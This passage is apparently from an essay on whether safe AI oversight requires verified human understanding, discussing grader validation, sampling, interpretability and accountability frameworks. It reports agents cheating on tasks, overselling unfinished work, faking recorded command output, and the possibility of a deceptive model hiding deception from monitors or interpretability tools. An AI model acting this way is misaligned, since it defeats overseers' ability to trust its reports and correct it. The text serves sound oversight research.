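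Evaluators can sometimes choose tasks that make cheating visible in the score. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. This was unintentional, and it pushed agents towards cheating. But if an examiner knows that a task is impossible, a correct flag shows that the agent cheated, without anyone having to read the transcript.

Some outcomes also take more judgement to assess than others. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One came from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where results can largely be assessed by timing the training. Another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, so the answer key was a set of judgements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting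 harder to measure.

If no proof or simple measurement is available, a person can redo a random sample of the AI's work by hand. Suppose the researcher's grader has judged 400 responses, and she marks 40 of them herself, chosen at random, and agrees with the grader every time. If about 27 of the 400 verdicts were wrong, a sample of 40 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time, so she can be fairly confident that the grader is wrong on no more than about 7% of the responses. This check depends on her own marking, but not on the grader's or the agent's.

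Wijk and colleagues used a sample to estimate how much evidence they were missing. During their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace them to agents in the transcripts. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six, so the first search had missed at least half of those that could be traced, but it was right that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI then provided a much larger set of transcripts. Using the same kind of test, the investigators estimated that the agents in it were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Because most of the transcripts lacked a small part of their agent's work, the investigators believed they had a little over 90% of the activity itself.

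A person can also test an assistant on cases with known answers before relying on it. Lotz and Wenzel compare this to a laboratory analyser, which technicians validate against reference samples and then don't recheck at every use. The researcher's grader suits this approach because it does the same job each time. She and her colleague could mark 50 responses by hand, including several refusals, and compare their marks with the grader's. They would soon find that it counts refusals as honest.

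The agent that designed the experiment is a poor candidate for validation against known cases because it gets a different task each time. Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating an agent's individual tools, such as a database search. This doesn't validate how the agent chooses tools and inputs, and they regard how to test such agents properly as an open question. Known cases are also no use as tests if the model has seen the answers, as Claude had for the Mary and John circuit, so examiners need unpublished cases.

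In both the sample and the known cases, the regress ends with a person who reads something short and decides what it means. People make mistakes, and two colleagues can share an error just as two models can. But step 5 is about relying on AI, and these checks don't rely on AI.

### Finding evidence and certifying a verdict

An examiner can use an AI model to find evidence without accepting its conclusions. The colleague could ask the agent where the grading code deals with refusals, open the file at that line and run the code on a refusal. If the agent sends him to the wrong line, he will probably notice. Once he has seen how the code handles a refusal, it no longer matters that an AI helped him find the line. But if he asks the agent whether the grader is fair and writes down its yes, his answer key depends on the agent being right.

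Marro and colleagues rely on the same difference when they ask models for specific errors. A person may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is correct, but can often confirm that one step in it is wrong. A verified error shows that the answer is wrong, no matter who found the error, but a search that finds no errors doesn't show that the answer is correct.

Evidence that an AI has selected can still mislead. Lotz and Wenzel cite a finding that when current models search the web for sources, between a quarter and a half of their citations don't support the specific claim. A person can catch this by reading the source, but it is harder to notice what the model left out. The investigators at OpenAI could read the passages that their agents chose, but often couldn't interpret them without much more context, and they worry that the selection made the attackers look better than they were.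 The transcripts themselves weren't wholly reliable either, because in roughly 7% of them agents had faked the recorded output of some of their own commands. Every case the investigators found, though, was a small and obvious test.

Examiners depend most on AI when it concludes that something isn't there. If an analysis agent reports that an attacker lied to Hugging Face, a person can look at the lie, but a report of no serious deception in 1,300 transcripts gives them no particular passage to check. Sampling by hand helps little with rare events. If five of the transcripts contained serious deception, a person who managed to read 100 at random would have only a one-in-three chance of coming across any of them.

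A clean report from an AI assistant can still be good evidence if the examiner knows how often the assistant misses things. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that the transcripts contain a certain kind of deception. If tests with planted examples show that the assistant would find it 90% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 2%. If the assistant would find it only half the time, the chance falls to 11%. If the assistant would hide any deception it found, the chance stays at 20%. Planted examples would reveal such an assistant only if it hid those too.

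## Whether safe oversight needs this understanding

According to step 6, safe oversight needs verified understanding, so oversight of AI systems has no sound basis if nobody can verify that the overseers understand them. But someone who relies on a well-tested AI assistant can have good reason to believe its report without reading its sources. Perhaps a manager who decides whether to release a model can rely on AI in the same way, without understanding the model or the experiments on it.

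The step requires that overseers understand the system and that someone has checked that they do. A manager who understands a model may make good decisions about it even if nobody has tested her understanding. The check is for the other people affected by her decisions, who can't see what she understands.

### Errors that testing leaves behind

The case for step 6 is strongest in safety research, where much of the work is hard to check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, calls a task *crisp* if its result is easy to verify and *fuzzy* if verifying it takes judgement. A programming contest is crisp because a program can run each entry against known answers. Writing the code for an experiment is fuzzy because nobody has a complete list of what that code should do. The researcher who requested an experiment on hidden mistakes didn't mention refusals, because she hadn't foreseen that there would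 be 200. To notice that the grader doesn't do what she intended, someone has to know both what she meant and how the grader works.

Agents' reports don't reliably show whether they did what someone asked. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, in 34.7% of the transcripts in one collection and 5.7% in another. An AI model judged the transcripts and people spot-checked its verdicts, so the figures are approximate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of successful runs were illegitimate. Newer models generally cheat less on any given benchmark, but people give them harder work, so the overall rate of cheating may not fall.

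Repeated testing can remove errors whether or not anyone understands the code, but only the errors that the tests reveal. Suppose agents try 50 methods of training a strong model with a weak supervisor, and a bug in the scoring program favours one method. Every run finishes and every software test passes. The favoured method wins each round, and the agents build on it. Running the experiment again with the same scorer would make everyone more confident without exposing the bug. Researchers are also more likely to look for a bug when a promising idea scores badly than when it scores well.

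In most fields, later work or a visible failure eventually exposes mistakes in research. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think* that alignment research lacks safe feedback of this kind. A company that relied on an overly optimistic safety assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone found the error, and the result could be catastrophic.

This is a good argument for having people understand the code behind an important safety claim, but it establishes less than step 6 does. Nobody can predict a trained model's behaviour from source code alone, so people could understand every line and still release something dangerous. The argument also depends on the lack of a better check. If someone showed that an automated reviewer reliably caught differences between what researchers intended and what their code did, people would have less need to read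 the code. Nobody has yet solved this problem for most experiments, and until someone does, a laboratory that accepted the argument could automate its research only as fast as people could follow it.

### Approval without understanding

Much current oversight doesn't require this understanding. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that a person can approve or reject an output without understanding anything about it. For example, several coding agents ask people to allow commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. Lumbroso doesn't object to short approvals, since they may follow careful thought, and he defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the content.

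Explanations don't necessarily prevent this. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In later work by Kim and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Reading a fluent safety case may therefore make a manager more willing to sign it but no better at judging it.

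Lumbroso also describes sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score for nonviolent offenders. Judges could follow or ignore a recommendation for an alternative to prison without giving a reason, provided the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants. A judge decided every case, but the pattern became visible only when economists analysed the cases together. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have reduced the disparity.

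Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) sets requirements for human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some that companies use for hiring or credit decisions. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can properly understand their relevant capacities and limitations, monitor them for malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to avoid relying on the output automatically, override it and stop the system.

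Article 14 therefore supports the first demand of step 6, that overseers understand the system. But knowing a system's capacities and limitations mostly means understanding its behaviour, and the article doesn't prescribe a test to show that overseers have this knowledge. It also doesn't govern a laboratory's decision to release a general-purpose model, so it is at most a precedent for that decision.

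### Improving the checks instead of reading the code

People move away from reading code as they advance through Boris Cherny's steps of AI adoption. The blog post *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?*, by Rentier Digital, summarises a thread he published in July 2026. At step 0, AI does nothing important. At step 1, a person works with one agent, and at step 2, with several in parallel. At step 3, agents review one another's work while people handle exceptions. At step 4, people set goals for perhaps a thousand agents and judge the outcomes.

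Cherny says that at step 3 people stop asking whether anyone read the code and start asking what context the model lacked. He puts Anthropic at step 3 and himself at step 4. Shibu (2026) reports in *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code* that Cherny writes detailed briefs for his agents and reviews summaries of their changes.

There is a good case for working this way. An engineer who reads and corrects one change improves that change, but if she also adds a test for the fault or writes down the requirement the agent didn't know about, she may improve every later change too. She also makes her knowledge available to colleagues, which reading code in private doesn't do.

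In Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*, Cherny says that people's most common mistake is not giving the model a way to verify its work. He describes asking Claude to rewrite a desktop app in another programming language, run the old app, take screenshots and compare them with the new version pixel by pixel. Because the old app showed what the new one should look like, nobody had to read the new code to check its appearance. But matching screenshots wouldn't show whether the new app stored passwords safely, and someone would have to realise that this matters before they could write a test for it.

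Rentier Digital objects that Cherny's steps measure how much agents do on their own, not whether they grasp why a task exists. In its example, an agent completes a task efficiently by going through a different account, which breaks a separation between websites that the owner had never written down. Rentier Digital suggests writing such rules where agents can read them, which is close to Cherny's own advice and works once someone knows which rule is missing.

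Cherny's approach suits software whose faults show quickly and are easy to reverse. A company can withdraw a bad version of an app and add a test to catch the same fault next time. The approach is harder to apply to safety evidence, because the checks may be wrong and the first clear sign of this could be the harm they were supposed to prevent. Cherny advises people to build trust in their checks before they automate further.

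### Mechanisms that nobody understands

Demanding that people understand how a model works inside may be a double standard. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* argues that scientists have no such understanding of comparably complex biological systems. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully knowing how these drugs work. Employers put people in high-stakes jobs based on their behaviour, without scanning their brains.

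The paper proposes a benchmark that compares all methods of interpreting a model by how well they predict its behaviour in four increasingly difficult settings. In a pilot on one small model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, predictions from a simple measurement of its internal activity fell to chance on unfamiliar data, while predictions from its behaviour remained good. Their Brier scores (the squared error of probability forecasts, where 0 is perfect) were 0.501 and 0.104 respectively. The pilot shows that a method can look good on familiar data and fail elsewhere, but one small model isn't enough to show that inspecting internals is generally the worse method.

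The comparison with medicine is only partly fair, because a model might behave differently when it is being tested, and lithium doesn't. Doctors also have decades of records about the same drug, while developers replace their models every few months. A psychiatrist can't fully explain how lithium works, but she still needs to know which doses are toxic and what the trials measured. Similarly, a manager doesn't need a theory of the model's internals but does need to understand the experiments on it. Comprehension audits already allow for this by requiring contributors to have only limited knowledge of internals.

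Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, would judge near-term risk by having large teams of people and AIs try to make a model misbehave. He cites GPT-4o's extreme flattery, which people noticed in the model's behaviour, traced to its causes through informal analysis, and fixed by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to identify a mechanism inside the model, though they did need to understand the training process well enough to find the cause. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as situations become more consequential and adversarial.

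A deceptive model could give the expected answer to every question, but disguising its internal workings seems harder, so there is reason to look inside it. Finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence of a problem, but current tools can miss mechanisms, so finding none would show little. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its internals so that a particular tool missed the deception. Neither inspection nor behavioural testing is likely to be reliable enough on its own if a safeguard has to prevent catastrophe 99.9% of the time.

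The alternative is to use several imperfect safeguards, such as testing a model's behaviour, monitoring its written reasoning and looking for warning signs in its internal activity. If each safeguard misses 20% of deceptive models and their misses are independent, three together miss 0.8%. As with AI checkers, the benefit shrinks if the safeguards tend to miss the same models.

On this view, human understanding is one useful safeguard, and oversight may still work without it if the other safeguards are good enough. It helps because people can make different mistakes from the AI tools, though they are less likely to if they learned everything they know from those tools. Someone also has to understand the safeguards well enough to notice when several would fail together.

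### When trust is a good substitute

People rely every day on experts and instruments they don't understand. A patient can have reasons to trust an anaesthetist's judgement without knowing how the anaesthetic works. She passed demanding examinations, the hospital records what happens to its patients, monitors sound an alarm if something goes wrong, and she can be held responsible if she is careless.

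Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, asks why relying on software agents should be harder to justify than relying on people. A colleague who approves a change is responsible for it, and others can question him about it. He works at a pace reviewers can follow. An outsider has to deceive him personally to mislead him, but can steer an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads. The colleague can also say that he isn't sure, whereas current models write almost equally fluently with or without a sound basis.

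These differences don't make people safe to rely on, as Dykstra acknowledges, but institutions have had centuries to develop ways of holding people accountable. A laboratory can supply some of what agents lack by testing an assistant on known cases, limiting what it may do and naming a person who answers for the result. But Dykstra warns that this person can become a "liability sink" who takes the blame without being able to understand or challenge what the system did.

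Whether to trust an AI assistant therefore depends on its job. Tests on known cases can justify relying on the researcher's grader, but they are a weaker reason to rely on the agent that designs her experiments. If that agent is closely related to the model under test, its good record on other work doesn't show that it will report that model's faults.

Lumbroso gives an example of justified reliance that is more favourable to AI. He supervised the creation of a mobile app without needing to read its code. He could verify that the app served its purpose by testing whether people would be able to do what he wanted with it. The AI systems sent him screenshots and reasons for their choices, but he could only read and question the technical reasons. Lumbroso offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim it shows that the method causes better results. He knew exactly what his app was for and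 could try it himself, while a manager can't try out most of the situations in which a new model might do harm.

### Making partial understanding accountable

Dykstra assumes that nobody fully understands large software systems and nobody ever will. He therefore aims for *accountable partial understanding*, in which people state the limits of what they understand, support it with evidence that others can inspect, and make someone responsible for it. Dykstra sets six conditions, which apply to the flat chart as follows.

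| Condition | What it would require for the chart |
|---|---|
| Stated scope and assumptions | The result covers these 400 problems and counts refusals as honest |
| Inspectable evidence | Others can read the responses and run the grading code themselves |
| Assigned responsibility | A named person accepts the result and answers challenges to it |
| Visible unknowns | Nobody knows what the model would have done on the problems it refused |
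| Ability to act | Someone can rerun the analysis or delay the release |
| Maintenance over time | A change to the model or grader leads people to review the result |

The evidence has to be independent of the agent that benefits from it. It isn't independent if the same agent writes a program, writes the tests and certifies that the tests are sufficient. Dykstra recommends using existing tests that the agent can't change, or a reviewer who reports to someone other than the agent.

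Each person needs to understand what their own decisions depend on, which varies by role. A developer should know what changed and which assumptions the change relies on. An auditor should know what the evidence supports and who accepted the remaining uncertainty. An executive should know which unknowns the company is accepting and which risks it can't pass on to a supplier. This is more demanding than requiring that someone in the company has read the code.

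Dykstra suggests two ways to test these arrangements. *Evidence linkage* is whether people can trace each claim to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. *Invalidation latency* is how long the organisation takes to notice that earlier evidence no longer applies. An auditor could measure invalidation latency by quietly changing the grader's version and timing how long it takes someone to question the chart.

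Dykstra calls the proposal a framework, not a finished method, and acknowledges that any list of unknowns will be incomplete. This is a serious limit here because, if nobody notices how the grader treats refusals, the researcher can complete all six rows without mentioning it. Her record will then look accountable but omit the assumption that matters most. An AI drafting the record could make the same omission. Accountable partial understanding can show others where someone's understanding ends only if somebody understands enough to find that boundary.

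### Signing an AI-written safety case

Suppose a company will release a model only if it hides at most 25% of its mistakes. An agent writes a 60-page safety case that relies mainly on the chart showing that the model hides 20%. As before, the 20% counts refusals as honest, and the rate is 40% on the problems the model attempted. A manager has to decide whether to sign the safety case.

| View | What she must understand | What she can leave to others |
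|---|---|---|
| Step 6, allowing for teams | How the grader produces the 20%, and why this supports release, as a test has confirmed | Parts that a colleague understands and has shown that he understands |
| Cherny's approach, extended to safety | What the release should achieve and whether the checks measure it | Reading the code |
| Judging by behaviour | Which situations testers tried and how well their predictions held in new ones | The model's internal mechanisms |
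| Several safeguards | What each safeguard would catch and where several might fail together | The detailed workings of each safeguard |
| Justified reliance | Why each person or tool deserves trust on this question | The work that those people and tools do |
| Accountable partial understanding | The scope of the claim, its assumptions and the unknowns she accepts | Evidence that others have inspected and answer for |

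All of these views require her to understand something before she can sign responsibly. The views differ over whether she must understand the work itself or only the reasons for trusting it. But trusting the grader is justified only if someone has tested it on refusals, and three safeguards that all use the grader share its fault. Even the views that don't require her to read code require somebody to know what the 20% measures.

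Testers who read the model's responses would soon notice how often it refuses, but under Cherny's approach, the company might learn this from users after the release and then add a check on refusals. That delay might be tolerable while refusing is the model's only visible fault. But if developers then trained it to refuse less, and it hid mistakes on the newly attempted problems at the same 40% rate, it would hide 160 mistakes in 400 problems instead of 80.

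Lumbroso proposes recording, for every important decision, what would have reversed it, in a form that others can test. The manager could write that she would not release the model if it hid more than 25% of its mistakes on the problems it attempted. Anyone with the counts could then check whether it exceeded that limit. If she can write only that a wrong safety case would stop the release, others have nothing to check.

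She should write the reversal condition unaided if it is meant to show what she understands, because an assistant could write a good one for her. Lumbroso suggests another test for a recommendation written by an AI. Someone predicts from the record how the recommendation should change if a particular fact changed, then gives the same AI the original task with and without that change. Suppose the AI recommends release on the grounds that the model under review hides fewer than 25% of its mistakes, but still recommends release when the figure is 40%. The stated reason may have had little influence on the recommendation. But the AI may also have lacked context or behaved inconsistently, so Lumbroso treats a mismatch as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

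How much the manager needs to understand also depends on what she can undo. Dykstra recommends giving AI systems less authority as the evidence for them gets thinner or the assumptions less certain. If nobody can explain the 20%, she could restrict the model to a few testers who know about the uncertainty, provided the company can withdraw it quickly. She would need much stronger grounds to publish the model's weights, because the company could never recall the copies. She could also wait to sign until someone has read the 200 refusals.
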